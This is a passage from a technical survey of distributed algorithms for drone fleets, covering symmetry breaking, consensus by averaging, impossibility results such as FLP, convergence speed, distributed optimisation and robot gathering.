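A third channel makes the task far easier. In Cole and Vishkin's method, each drone writes its number in binary and compares it with the number of its clockwise neighbour. It finds the lowest position where the two differ, and its new number records that position and its own digit there. A drone with 10110 whose neighbour has 10010 finds the difference at position 2, counting from 0 at the right, so its new number stands for "position 2, digit 1". Neighbours cannot get the same new number, because they would need to have the same digit at a position where their digits differ.

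Numbers up to 99 have seven binary digits, so one round leaves at most 14 possible values. The second round leaves at most 8, and the third at most 6. Three more rounds, for a total of six, remove the three surplus values one at a time. In each of these rounds, every drone that has the value being removed switches to a channel that neither neighbour is using.

The number of rounds grows like log* n (read "log star"), the number of times you have to take the base-2 logarithm, starting from n, to reach 1 or less. For n = 65,536 the results are 16, 4, 2 and 1, so log* n is 4. It does not exceed 5 until n has almost 20,000 digits.

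Linial proved that every method needs at least a constant multiple of log* n rounds. A short proof uses the fact that a t-round rule is a table that gives a colour to each window of numbers held by 2t + 1 consecutive agents. We need only consider windows whose numbers increase. The colour must change when the window moves along by one agent. We then drop the last number from the window and label the shorter window with the set of all colours the table could have given as the dropped number varied. Windows shifted by one agent still get different labels, and c colours become at most 2^c labels. After 2t steps the window holds one number, and each of the n numbers needs its own label. Repeated exponentials starting from three can reach n only if t is at least about half of log* n.

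For any fleet that could exist, this lower bound is a round or two, so in practice three-colouring takes few rounds. The gap between six rounds and 49 matters much more to a designer. With one more channel, agents no longer need information from across the ring and can do the task almost entirely with their neighbours.

According to *Impossibility of One-Way One-Round Quantum 4-Coloring via Matrix-Space Stability* (2026), Linial's bound holds with or without random numbers for every fixed number of colours from three upwards. The discovery in September 2026 that quantum messages can beat the bound was a surprise. In *Quantum Advantage for Distributed Symmetry Breaking*, Flin, Li and Suomela (2026) give a method that three-colours a ring of any known size in four rounds, with a failure probability that can be made to shrink arbitrarily fast as n grows. In a ring with an agreed direction, each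 agent prepares two entangled quantum registers, sends one to the next agent and measures the other together with the one it receives. This gives a colouring with 20,000 colours, which three ordinary rounds then reduce to three.

The researchers had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 to help prove that this was impossible with quantum messages, even with many colours, but the model found the method instead. Some chance of failure may be unavoidable, since *Distributed Quantum Algorithms Cannot Color Cycles with Probability 1* (2026) rules out guaranteed success for anonymous agents. These results don't help a fleet with ordinary radios, but they show that Linial's bound depends on whether messages are quantum or classical, as well as on how far they travel.

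### Proportions and counts

Often the agents need only the answer to a question about the whole group, not a leader or different roles. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2010), in *Distributed anonymous discrete function computation and averaging*, ask which questions anonymous deterministic agents can answer on a fixed network when each has a small memory that does not grow with the network. The agents do not know the size of the group. Their outputs must eventually settle on the right answer, but the agents need not know when this has happened.

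The agents cannot answer a question if its answer depends on anything except the proportions of their initial values. Suppose one drone in a ring of five has spotted fire. A ring of ten that repeats this pattern twice has two drones that have spotted fire. By the argument that ruled out leader election, each drone in the large ring always matches its counterpart in the small one, so the drones in both rings must give the same answer. They therefore cannot determine whether exactly one drone has seen fire, how many drones there are, or whether the number of sightings is odd.

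A majority vote is possible because it depends only on a proportion. If 90% of the drones on a ring are flying anticlockwise, the other 10% can find this out and turn round. Hendrickx and colleagues prove that agents can answer any question that reduces to finitely many linear inequalities with rational coefficients between the proportions. The underlying algorithm computes a rounded average in time of order n². They could not determine whether agents can test if a proportion is at most π/4, although a good approximation is possible. With unlimited memory, the agents can work out the exact proportions, but not the counts.

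"Has any drone seen fire?" is also a question about proportions, because the answer is yes when the share of drones that have seen fire is above zero. Each drone switches its output to yes when it sees fire or receives a yes from a neighbour, and in a connected network the outputs settle within n steps. However, a drone whose output is still no can never tell whether a yes is on its way.

A single leader makes counting possible because it forms a group whose size every agent knows. If the leader sent six messages and every other drone received exactly one, there are six other drones. In *Computation in Anonymous Directed Dynamic Networks*, Di Luna and Viglietta (2026) turn this reasoning into equations for networks whose one-way links may change completely every round. They require only that in each round a chain of links leads from every agent to every other, and that after sending a message,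 agents learn how many links carried it.

With one leader, every agent can output n and stop within 2n − 1 rounds, and Di Luna and Viglietta prove that no method has a better worst case. Ten drones therefore need at most 19 rounds. The best earlier guarantee for such networks was exponential in n log n, and even for two-way links it was 3n − 2 rounds, or 28 for ten drones. Agents with distinct names need n rounds, so anonymity adds at most n − 1. Knowing when to stop is much of the difficulty, because an agent may have the right number well before it can rule out a larger network that would have looked the same. The messages must also carry long histories. When agents can broadcast only one bit per round, the best method Di Luna and Viglietta cite takes on the order of n³ log² n rounds to settle on the right count.

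### One possible crash

All the round counts so far assume that messages arrive on time. In an asynchronous system, a message can take any finite time, the agents have no common clock, and they cannot tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Suppose three drones must decide whether to fly round a fire clockwise or anticlockwise. Each starts with a preference, both outcomes must be possible, decisions are final, and all drones that decide must decide alike. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic program can guarantee a decision if even one agent might crash, although the network delivers every message correctly.

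A state of the whole system is open if either decision could still follow, and settled if only one could. The proof first shows that some starting state is open. If every starting state were settled, some would lead to clockwise and others to anticlockwise. Changing one of the first kind into one of the second, one drone's preference at a time, would at some point flip the outcome. The states just before and after the flip differ only in one drone's preference. But if that drone crashes before sending anything, the others cannot tell the two states apart and must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

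The next step is to show that bad timing can keep the system open for ever. Take an open state and a message waiting for drone P, and suppose that delivering this message always settles the system, whatever happens beforehand. Then there are two states, one event apart, such that delivering the message settles the first on clockwise and the second on anticlockwise. There are two cases:

- If the event between them happens at another drone, it does not interfere with the delivery, so the two can occur in either order. A system settled on clockwise could then become settled on anticlockwise, which is impossible.
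- If the event happens at P, let P go silent. The others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But P may only be slow, and when it wakes up, its delayed events can still lead to either outcome. This contradicts the decision already made.

So there is always a way to deliver the message and leave the decision open. Repeating this for each waiting message in turn gives a run in which every message arrives and no drone ever decides. The program fails in this run even though no drone crashes, because it has to tolerate a possible crash.

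Such a run needs very unlucky timing, and Fischer and colleagues suggested two ways to make agreement possible in practice. One is to require a decision only with probability 1, which lets agents use random choices. The other is to make realistic assumptions about delays so that agents can use time limits. They also gave a program that works if a majority of the agents are alive at the start and none dies while it is running.

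The theorem does not apply to rules that only approach agreement, because no agent ever has to make a final decision. The proof depends on a single event that flips the outcome from one value to the other. When drones repeatedly average their estimates of the wind speed, a late message may only slightly change the value they are approaching, and under suitable conditions the estimates keep getting closer. The difficulty returns if the drones must use that value to choose between two actions. Two drones with values of 0.499 and 0.501 agree for almost any practical purpose, but if they round to the nearest whole number to choose a direction around the fire, they will go opposite ways.

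## Reaching agreement by averaging with neighbours, from 1984

Because finding the best local rules is usually intractable, designers often choose a simple rule and then prove what it achieves. Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984) gave this reason in *Convergence Theories of Distributed Iterative Processes* for studying rules whose form is fixed in advance. The simplest such rule for reaching agreement has each agent repeatedly replace its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. The group reaches consensus if all the values approach a common value.

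Researchers in three fields arrived at this rule for different reasons. Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986, first submitted in February 1984) wanted several processors to minimise an objective function together without waiting for each other. In their model, a processor may compute, send or sit idle at any time, and messages can arrive late. A processor that receives messages averages their contents with its own current vector. If the processors stop computing and only average, they converge to a common vector, provided that delays and the gaps between messages are bounded, every value received gets at least some minimum weight, and information can travel from each computing processor to all the others.

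Scripting the path of every bird in a flock is too much work for computer animators. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) instead simulated the birds and let the flock's motion come from their individual behaviour. A SIGGRAPH teaching page of the same name lists the rules in order of precedence: avoid collisions, match the velocity of neighbours, and stay close to them. Velocity matching is a form of averaging, but Reynolds did not need to prove convergence because he only wanted the flock to look convincing.

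In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), the physicists Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues kept only the matching rule. They simulated points that all move at the same speed. At each step, a point takes the average direction of all points within distance 1, including itself, plus a random error. With 300 points in a square of side 25 and little noise, groups formed and moved off in different directions. In a square of side 5 with the same noise, all the points came to move in the same direction, although none of them could detect the whole group and their neighbours kept changing.

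Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003) set out to explain those simulations with a theorem in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, which brought the subject to the attention of many control engineers. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2007) pointed out in *Comments on "Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules"* that the 2003 paper's update equations are a special case of their own model from the 1980s, and that its main convergence results are essentially the same as the earlier ones.

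### Three agents in a line

Suppose three drones in a line hold the estimates 0, 0 and 9, and drone 2 is linked to both others. At each step, every drone replaces its value with the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values.

| Step | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.58 | 3.13 |

The values tend to 18/7, or about 2.57, whereas the mean of the starting values is 3. In the total 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃, each drone's value is multiplied by the number of values that drone averages. This total starts at 18 and stays there, because each drone's value enters as many averages as its multiplier. Once all three values equal some number c, the total is 7c, so c = 18/7. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis show in *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging* that, in fixed two-way networks, an agent's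 influence on the result is proportional to the number of values it averages. Drone 3 has a weight of 2/7 instead of 1/3, so the only high reading counts for less than it would in the mean.

Metropolis weights correct this. Each link gets the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of links of whichever of its two agents has more, and each agent puts the rest of its weight on its own value. Both links in the line get 1/3, so drone 3's new value is two thirds of its own value plus one third of drone 2's. The values become 0, 3 and 6, then 1, 3 and 5, and they tend to the mean, 3, because each link has the same weight in both directions. Whatever one agent loses over a link, the other gains, so the sum stays at 9. In the first step, for example, drone 3 loses 3 and drone 2 gains 3.

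To achieve this accuracy, drones must send each other the number of links they have, and in this example they also agree more slowly. The gap between drones 1 and 3 shrinks by a third at each step, compared with half under plain averaging.

On a fixed network, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis get the exact mean by running plain averaging twice and dividing the second result by the first. In the first run, each agent starts with 1 divided by the number of values it averages. In the second, it starts with its estimate divided by that number. In this example, the first run goes from 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 to 3/7, and the second goes from 0, 0 and 4.5 to 9/7, so the mean is 3. Drones that combine measurements of wind speed usually need the mean, but drones that only need a common heading don't need this method.

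### The joint connectivity theorem

The links between moving drones change, so the weights do too. Jadbabaie and colleagues write the plain averaging rule as x(t + 1) = F(t)x(t), where x lists the headings and F(t) is the matrix of weights for the graph at time t. They prove that all the headings converge to one value, whatever they were at the start, if time can be divided into consecutive intervals of bounded length and the graphs that occur in each interval are jointly connected.

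For example, suppose drones 1 and 2 are linked at the first step, drones 2 and 3 at the second, and so on alternately. The graph is never connected, but the two links together join all three drones. Starting from 0, 0 and 9, the values after two steps are 0, 4.5 and 4.5, and after four steps they are 2.25, 3.375 and 3.375. Multiplying the four weight matrices together shows how each drone's value depends on the starting values:

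```
6/16   6/16   4/16
5/16   5/16   6/16
5/16   5/16   6/16
```

The rows are already similar. If they became identical, every drone would hold the same weighted sum of the starting values. The theorem therefore comes down to showing that the rows of a long product of weight matrices become identical, and the proof has four steps:

1. Every weight matrix has non-negative entries, rows that sum to 1 and a positive diagonal, since each agent gives some weight to its own value. Products of such matrices have the same properties.
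2. The positive diagonals stop any contact from being lost. If drone 1 hears drone 2 once during an interval, it keeps part of what it heard at every later step. So the product over the interval has a positive entry wherever the pooled graph has a link.
3. If the pooled graph is connected, repeating that interval carries every agent's value to every other agent. The powers of the product then tend to a matrix with identical rows. A matrix with this property is called ergodic.
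4. Real intervals differ from each other, so the powers of a single matrix are not enough. A theorem that Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1963 deals with this. Take a finite set of matrices such that every finite product of them is ergodic. Then every infinite product tends to a matrix with identical rows.

The last step relies on the bound on interval length. A group of n agents has only finitely many possible graphs, so intervals of bounded length can produce only finitely many different products. Without the bound there could be infinitely many, and Wolfowitz's theorem would not apply.

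Jadbabaie and colleagues also add a leader that keeps a fixed heading and ignores everyone else. All the followers converge to the leader's heading if the leader and followers are jointly connected over each interval. A follower does not need to detect the leader directly or know which of its neighbours is the leader.

### What the theorem leaves out

A common objection is that the theorem assumes the connectivity that a flock has to achieve. Headings determine where the agents go, which determines who can detect whom, which affects the headings. Jadbabaie and colleagues ignore this loop because it would be difficult to analyse, and let the links change in any way that satisfies the connectivity condition. They acknowledge that agents that start far apart with a short sensing range would probably split into groups with different headings, as happened in the 1995 simulations at low density.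 The theorem is more useful to a designer than to a biologist, because a designer can add motion rules that keep the graph connected.

An earlier paper by Chazelle, *The Total s-Energy of a Multiagent System* (2010), does include the loop. In its flocking model, positions determine the links, and the network eventually stops changing, though possibly as several separate flocks. The bound on how long this takes is a tower of twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows like log n. A tower of height five has 19,729 digits. The worst case can take this long because two flocks with almost the same velocity may need an immense time to meet. Such cases require very precise starting conditions, but they show that the motion rule alone does not guarantee a useful general limit on how long the links take to settle.

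The theorem also omits noise, which was the main subject of the physicists' paper. Vicsek and colleagues lowered the noise gradually and found that order appeared below a critical level. They concluded that this order grows continuously from zero, but researchers later disputed the kind of transition. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) still found a continuous one at low speeds with up to 131,044 particles, while *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018) treats it as settled that the transition is abrupt. The theorem can explain why averaging aligns a connected group, but because it leaves out noise, it can't show which kind of transition occurs or how much noise the alignment survives.

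Averaging headings as ordinary numbers can also give the wrong direction. Two drones heading just either side of north, at 1° and 359°, have an average heading of 180°, so both would turn south. Jadbabaie and colleagues point out this flaw in the linear rule they analyse. The 1995 simulations avoided it by averaging the sines and cosines of the headings, but the theorem does not cover that rule.

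### Why the variance can rise

Proving convergence with a Lyapunov function would be simpler. The obvious candidate is the variance, here the sum of squared distances from the mean, but one could try any quadratic function, meaning a weighted sum of squares and products of the values. The same function would have to work for every connected graph, since the links can change at any step. Jadbabaie and colleagues tried this approach first, then established by computer that no quadratic function works for all connected graphs on ten agents. They could not find a simple example to show why.

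In *On the Nonexistence of Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Consensus Algorithms*, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis (2007) found a network of eight agents in which averaging can increase the variance. Hub A has the value 5 and is linked to three agents with the value 2. Hub B has the value −5 and is linked to two agents with the value −3. The eighth agent has the value 0 and is linked to both hubs. After one round of plain averaging, hub A drops to 2.2 and hub B rises to −2.75, but the three agents around A rise to 3.5 and the two around B fall to −4. The sum of squared deviations from the mean increases from 80 to about 80.68, because each hub pulls several agents away from the mean, which outweighs the hub's own move towards it.

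A symmetry argument rules out every other quadratic function. Suppose some quadratic function never rises on any connected graph. Renaming the agents keeps a connected graph connected, so the function still works after any renaming, and so does the sum over all renamings. That sum treats all agents alike and is zero when they agree, and the only quadratic functions with both properties are multiples of the variance. Since the variance can rise, no such function exists for eight or more agents.

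Quadratic functions work when every graph preserves the same weighted sum of the values, with positive weights. Under plain averaging, the preserved sum depends on each agent's number of links, so it changes with the graph. Metropolis weights always preserve the ordinary sum, so the variance never rises. Jadbabaie and colleagues offer another rule of this kind, in which each agent moves towards its neighbours by 1/g of the sum of its differences from them, where g is larger than the number of agents. The proof is easier, but every agent has to know an upper bound on the size of the group.

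### The shrinking hull

In the example with two hubs, the distance between the highest and lowest values falls from 10 to 7.5 while the variance rises. This distance cannot increase, because an average lies between the values that go into it. *Consensus in non-commutative spaces* (2010) traces the use of this distance as a Lyapunov function for averaging to Tsitsiklis's early work.

It also gives a short proof for the drones whose links alternate. Every entry in the matrix for four steps is at least 1/4, so each drone's new value gives a weight of at least 1/4 to each of the old highest and lowest values. The new values therefore all lie in the middle half of the old range, and the range at least halves every four steps. In fact it falls from 9 to 1.125.

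Luc Moreau extended this reasoning in 2005 to values with several coordinates, such as points on a map. He used their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the points. An agent that averages never leaves the hull. An agent at a corner moves inwards as soon as it hears from an agent elsewhere, and it cannot return to that corner because it always keeps some weight on its own position. If the agents have enough contact within a bounded time, the hull must shrink towards a point. The argument also covers nonlinear rules, provided they are suitably continuous and move each agent strictly inside the hull of its own point and its neighbours' points.

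Moreau's proof also allows one-way links, as long as the links pooled over each interval of some bounded length let at least one agent's value reach all the others. The bound cannot simply be dropped. Suppose drone A is at 0, drone C is at 1 and drone B is between them.

- B listens to C until it is within 0.1 of C's value. C then listens to B once and moves by at most 0.05.
- B listens to A until it is within 0.1 of A's value, and A listens to B once.
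- They repeat this for ever, but B halves the distance of 0.1 in each new round.

A and C each move by at most 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.1, so they stay at least 0.8 apart. The links in every round join all three drones, but the rounds keep getting longer. With two-way links this cannot happen, because C would move towards B whenever B listened to it. According to Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis, later proofs showed that two-way links need no bound on the intervals, which answered a question the 2003 paper had left open.

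### Eigenvalues and delay

The matrix and hull proofs handle changing links well but give poor estimates of speed. Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray's 2004 analysis gives exact speeds for a fixed graph. In their rule, each agent continuously changes its value at a rate equal to the sum of its neighbours' differences from it, which in terms of the Laplacian L is dx/dt = −Lx. The Laplacian of the three-drone line has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, and starting from 0, 0 and 9 the values are

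x₁ = 3 − 4.5e^(−t) + 1.5e^(−3t)
x₂ = 3 − 3e^(−3t)
x₃ = 3 + 4.5e^(−t) + 1.5e^(−3t).

The constant part, 3, is the mean and corresponds to the eigenvalue 0. The other parts decay at rates 1 and 3. The slower one lasts longest, so the second-smallest eigenvalue, 1, determines the long-run speed of convergence. If time is in seconds, the gap between the end drones is 9e^(−t), which falls below 0.1 after 4.5 seconds.

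The same method gives a limit on delay. Suppose every difference reaches the agents τ seconds late. The part of the motion with eigenvalue λ then follows dy/dt = −λy(t − τ). If the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, it sustains an oscillation instead of damping it. This happens at τ = π/(2λ), which is smallest for the largest eigenvalue, so the group agrees only if τ is less than π divided by twice the largest eigenvalue. For the three drones the limit is π/6, or about 0.52 seconds.

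Changing the links to raise the second-smallest eigenvalue speeds up agreement, but it can also raise the largest eigenvalue, which reduces the delay the group tolerates. Ten drones linked in a line have a second-smallest eigenvalue of about 0.098 and a largest of 3.90. In a star, where nine drones are each linked only to the tenth, these are 1 and 10. The star agrees about ten times as fast, but it tolerates delays of only up to 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.40 for the line. Making every drone respond more gently raises the tolerance but slows agreement in proportion.

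The limit does not apply to the rule Tsitsiklis and colleagues studied in the 1980s, which allows any bounded delay. Their agents combine old messages with their own current values, so every update stays within the range of recent values and the group cannot overshoot. Olfati-Saber and Murray's agents use a late measurement of the difference between their own values and their neighbours', so their own values are out of date too. The 1980s rule is therefore much safer when delays are long, although the final value will generally not be the mean.

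### How many steps agreement takes

In 1984 Bertsekas and colleagues wrote that little was known about the speed of such methods. For fixed networks there are now fairly complete answers. On a line of n agents with Metropolis weights, the slowest part of the disagreement is multiplied at each step by

1 − (2/3)(1 − cos(π/n)),

which is about 1 − π²/(3n²) for large n. To shrink it by a factor of 100 takes about 139 steps with ten agents and about 14,000 with a hundred. Ten times as many agents need a hundred times as many steps, because each step spreads a value back as well as forward.

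Better weights cannot make this much faster. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis prove that a fixed linear rule on a line of n agents needs at least on the order of n² steps, even with negative weights, as long as every agent's starting value has a reasonable share in the result. Without that condition, a rule can be much faster. For example, every agent could copy the neighbour closer to one chosen agent. Within n steps they would all hold that agent's starting value, rather than a value based on the whole group's measurements.

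Plain averaging on a fixed network can take on the order of n³ steps in the worst case, for example when a long chain joins two crowded clusters. The agent at each end of the chain gives very little weight to the value arriving along it, because it also averages the values of many neighbours in its own cluster. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis suggest speeding up agreement by deleting links until the network is a tree, which has no loops, and rescaling the starting values to recover the mean. This guarantees agreement within about n² steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. But a tree splits in two if any link fails, so a designer who expects failures may prefer the slower network.

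Agreement can take far longer when the links are one-way and change over time. Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis divide the agents into two halves, with all values at 1 in one half and −1 in the other, and repeat a cycle of B steps. In the first step, one agent in each half hears one agent from the other half. For the next B − 2 steps, these two agents listen only to their own halves, and their values return nearly to where they started. In the last step, the rest of each half hears its agent's slightly changed value. With ten agents and a cycle of five steps, the gap shrinks by only 0.053% per cycle, so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes about 43,000 steps. The number of steps grows exponentially with B. Hardly any real network would follow this schedule, but the example shows that joint connectivity alone does not guarantee agreement within a practical time.

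For two-way links, Chazelle and Karntikoon (2024), in *The s-Energy and Its Applications*, relate the time to the number of separate pieces in the network. They place the agents on a line by value and draw each link as the interval between its ends. Overlapping intervals merge into blocks. For a number s between 0 and 1, the s-energy is the sum of the block lengths, each raised to the power s, over all steps. A step in which some link joins values at least ε apart adds at least ε^s to this sum, so dividing an upper bound on the s-energy by ε^s gives an upper bound on the number of such steps.

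Suppose the network never has more than m pieces and no positive weight is less than ρ. For a class of rules that includes Metropolis weights, the number of steps is at most a constant multiple of

((n²/ρ) · log(1/ε))^m.

When the network is always connected, m is 1. On a line, ρ is 1/3, and the bound then grows like n², as in the direct calculation. With more pieces, the logarithm is raised to a higher power, because each piece can settle almost completely before a link joins it to another, and then the settling has to start again. For plain averaging, the bound has an extra factor of (1/ρ)^(n−1), which is very large for large groups.

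Earlier bounds for changing networks used the power n − 1, even though networks that are always connected need only the power 1. Chazelle and Karntikoon's result explains this difference, and it suggests that a designer should keep the number of pieces small when full connection is impossible. The bound counts only steps in which distant values are in contact, because a network could otherwise delay agreement indefinitely by having no links. It therefore can't be used to calculate how much time a drone must wait for agreement.

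### From averaging to optimisation

Agreement is often only part of the task. Suppose each drone has its own cost function, which depends on where a shared relay station goes, and the team wants the location with the lowest total cost. No drone knows the other drones' functions. Angelia Nedić and Asuman Ozdaglar published a method for such problems in 2009. At each step, every agent averages with its neighbours and then takes a small step downhill on its own cost:

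x_i(new) = Σ_j w_ij x_j − α · g_i.

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's value, α is the step size, and g_i is the slope of agent i's cost at x_i. If the cost has a sharp corner at x_i, g_i can be the slope of any line that touches the corner and never rises above the curve. The method assumes convex costs, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Taking the mean of both sides over the n agents shows why this works. If the weights preserve the sum, averaging with neighbours leaves the mean unchanged, so the mean moves by −α/n times the sum of all the agents' slopes. This is almost an ordinary downhill step on the total cost. It differs slightly because the agents measure their slopes at different points, but the averaging keeps those points close together.

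Suppose the three drones have the costs ½x², ½x² and ½(x − 9)², so that the total is lowest at 3. With Metropolis weights and α = 0.1, the drones settle at about 2.10, 2.73 and 4.17, because averaging pulls them together while each drone's own cost pulls it back towards the value where that cost is lowest. With α = 0.01, they settle at 2.88, 2.97 and 3.15. Steps that shrink over time, such as 1/k at step k, bring them all to 3, but progress becomes slow. With plain averaging, small steps would take them near 18/7 instead, because the better-connected drone 2 would count for more. With the costs |x|, |x| and |x − 9|, the drones would move towards the median, 0, so a single faulty reading of 9 would do much less harm.

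Nedić and Ozdaglar's method resembles the one Tsitsiklis and colleagues described in the 1980s, which also combines averaging with steps downhill. In the earlier method, all the processors work on one shared cost function, and they keep the convergence properties of a central method if delays and gaps between messages are not too large. Nedić and Ozdaglar split the cost function between the agents, which suits a team in which each drone has private data. The split also makes the weights more important, because they now determine which total the team minimises.

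### Biased sensors and motors

All these proofs assume that an agent stays where it is when it measures no difference from its neighbours. Real sensors have calibration errors, and some motors cannot run in reverse. In *Shifted Interaction Functions*, Xu, Morella Violeta and García de Marina (2026) analyse the continuous averaging rule on a fixed connected network when such errors are constant. Persistent random errors and agents that deliberately send false values need separate analyses.

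A small bias in one sensor is enough to stop the group from ever coming to rest. Suppose the three drones in a line are averaging their positions, and a sensor error adds 0.3 metres per second to drone 3's speed. All three end up moving at 0.1 metres per second, with drone 2 staying 0.1 metres ahead of drone 1 and drone 3 staying 0.2 metres ahead of drone 2. At these distances, the corrections divide the error equally among the drones. Xu and colleagues give a general formula for the drift and the final gaps when sensors are linear. If drones control their acceleration instead of their speed, a similar bias in their motors can give the group a constant acceleration, which is more dangerous because the speed keeps growing.

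The group can split if the sensors also saturate, meaning that their readings level off at large distances. In one of the paper's simulations, three agents that could all sense each other split into two clusters, with agents 1 and 3 moving at one velocity and agent 2 at another, so the distance between the clusters kept growing. This happens because saturation limits how strongly the agents can correct for errors. Suppose there are two agents, neither one's reading of the distance to the other can exceed 1 in size, and constant errors push them apart at a combined 3 metres per second. The corrections can bring them together at no more than 2 metres per second, so they never stop moving apart. With unsaturated linear sensors, the correction would grow with distance until it balanced the error.

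Xu and colleagues prove that the velocities align exponentially fast if every sensor's reading rises with distance at a rate between two fixed positive limits. In a simulation that met this condition, the sensors had biases and a component that levelled off, but a small linear term kept their readings rising, and all the velocities aligned. The proof resembles the shrinking-range argument, applied to velocities instead of positions. Even when the sensors saturate, the highest velocity never rises and the lowest never falls, but the gap between them is certain to close only if the readings keep rising with distance.

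Faults in the motors are easier to check for. If the sensors are accurate and the agents' speed ranges overlap by more than a single point, all the velocities converge to one value, even when some motors saturate or ignore small commands. The agents may still drift together or keep fixed gaps. Holding one agent still stops the drift if the others can also stop, but the gaps can remain. An engineer who tests only whether the drones' velocities match could therefore miss a calibration error that is slowly carrying the whole team away from the fire.

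## Gathering, flocking, covering an area and holding a shape, from 1999

The averaging theorems take the links as given, but a rule that moves the agents can break the links it needs.

For example, eight drones might be spread along a straight road, each able to see 1 kilometre. Three are at 0 km, one is at 0.9, one is at 1.8 and three are at 2.7, so the graph is connected. Each drone moves to the average position of all the drones it can see, including itself. The drone at 0.9 sees three drones behind it and one ahead, so it moves back to 0.54. The one at 1.8 moves to 2.16 in the same way. These two are now 1.62 km apart and can no longer see each other. The team has split into two groups of four, and each will gather at its own point.

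### Gathering without losing anyone

Ando, Oasa, Suzuki and Yamashita published a rule in 1999 that prevents this. Their agents are anonymous and memoryless, have no shared map or compass, and see every other agent within a distance V. Flocchini, in *Memoryless gathering of mobile robotic sensors*, sets out what an agent does each time it acts:

1. It finds the smallest circle that encloses itself and all the agents it can see.
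2. It heads straight for the centre of that circle.
3. It stops early if it has to, so that it ends up within V/2 of the midpoint between its old position and that of each agent it saw.

The third step preserves the links. Two agents that see each other both stay inside the same disk of diameter V, so they cannot end up more than V apart, whether one or both of them move.

In the example, the centre of the circle depends only on the outermost drones in view, so three drones in one place have the same effect as one. If all eight act in every round, the outer groups move to 0.45 and 2.25 while the middle two stay where they are, and after four rounds they all meet at 1.35. Step 3 never limits a move along a line, but it can in the plane. Suppose a drone has one neighbour 1 km to the north-east, one 1 km to the south-east and one right beside it. The centre of the circle is 707 metres to the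 east, but the drone must stop after 500 metres because the neighbour beside it might fly 500 metres west in the same round.

The convergence proof uses the shrinking hull again, since the preserved links keep the graph connected if it starts connected. Most of the remaining work is to show that the hull shrinks to a point rather than stalling at a larger size. Real drones cannot all occupy one point, but Flocchini notes that slight changes to the rule let the agents converge without colliding.

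Preserving every link can restrict agents more than necessary. *Distributed Control of Robotic Networks* (Bullo, Cortés and Martínez, 2009) shows that two agents can ignore the link between them if a third agent is closer to both than they are to each other. The remaining links still connect the group, and each agent can work out on its own which ones to keep. For robots in a building, the book cuts each disk down to a convex region without walls. If both robots stay in that region, the straight line between them stays clear.

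All of this assumes that the agents acting in a round look at the same moment and finish moving before anyone looks again. *Separating Bounded and Unbounded Asynchrony for Autonomous Robots* (Kostitsyna, Navarra and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with five robots in which slightly overlapping actions break a link, even when every move is exact and instantaneous. Three robots stay still. The other two look at different times, so they compute their limits from different positions and no longer share a disk.

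Their own rule allows for this with much smaller steps. A robot considers only neighbours more than half as far away as the farthest one it can see. For each of these, it stays inside a disk that touches its current position and lies in that neighbour's direction. The disk's radius is one eighth of the distance to the farthest neighbour, divided by k if another robot may act up to k times during one of its moves. With the farthest neighbour 1 km away and k = 5, the radius is 25 metres. The rule works for any fixed k, and a robot does not need to know V.

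Kostitsyna and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on k, no rule that tolerates even modest measurement errors can guarantee gathering while preserving all the original links. Every rule known at the time for agents with limited vision preserved these links. A designer who wants to use such a rule therefore needs some bound on how long a slow drone can take.

### Two robots that cannot be sure of meeting

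Getting two robots ever closer together is easier than getting them to meet. If each robot moves to the midpoint between them whenever it acts, the distance shrinks towards zero. But if they take turns, each move halves the distance, so they never meet. Suzuki and Yamashita (1999), in *Distributed Anonymous Mobile Robots*, proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee that two memoryless robots meet in finitely many steps, even if each always sees the other. In their model, any subset of the robots may act in a given round, and the robots share no coordinate system.

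The proof assumes that such a rule exists and first shows that, from some positions, the rule moves one robot to the other's location while the other stays. To show this, it supposes there are no such positions and considers the last round before the robots meet.

- If both robots moved to a new point, let only one of them act. They do not meet.
- If one robot moved to the other's location while the other was inactive, let both act. The second robot then leaves, so they miss each other.

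Repeating this postpones the meeting for ever, so positions of the required kind must exist. We can then turn and shift the private coordinate system of the robot that moves until its view matches that of the robot that stays. Both robots now run the same program on the same input, so both stay. Neither remembers anything, so they stay for ever.

The theorem fails if any of several conditions changes. If both robots always act at the same time, they meet immediately by going to the midpoint. If they can run different programs, one can wait while the other goes to it. *Minimum algorithm sizes for the gathering and related problems* (2023) explores this approach, including for larger groups. Robots with memory can also meet. In Suzuki and Yamashita's method, each robot moves at right angles to the line between them until it has seen the other change position twice. By then each knows the other's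 line of travel and can work out both starting points, so they meet halfway between those points. The movements serve as messages, as the first controller's action did in Witsenhausen's problem. *Erratum* (Suzuki and Yamashita, 2006) makes a minor correction to this signalling method that does not affect the main results.

Three or more memoryless robots can meet if they can tell whether a location holds one robot or several. They first create a single location with at least two robots, and then the others go there. Flocchini reports that if robots have neither that ability nor any agreement on axes, gathering in finite time is impossible for larger groups too, no matter how much memory they have.

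### Flocking

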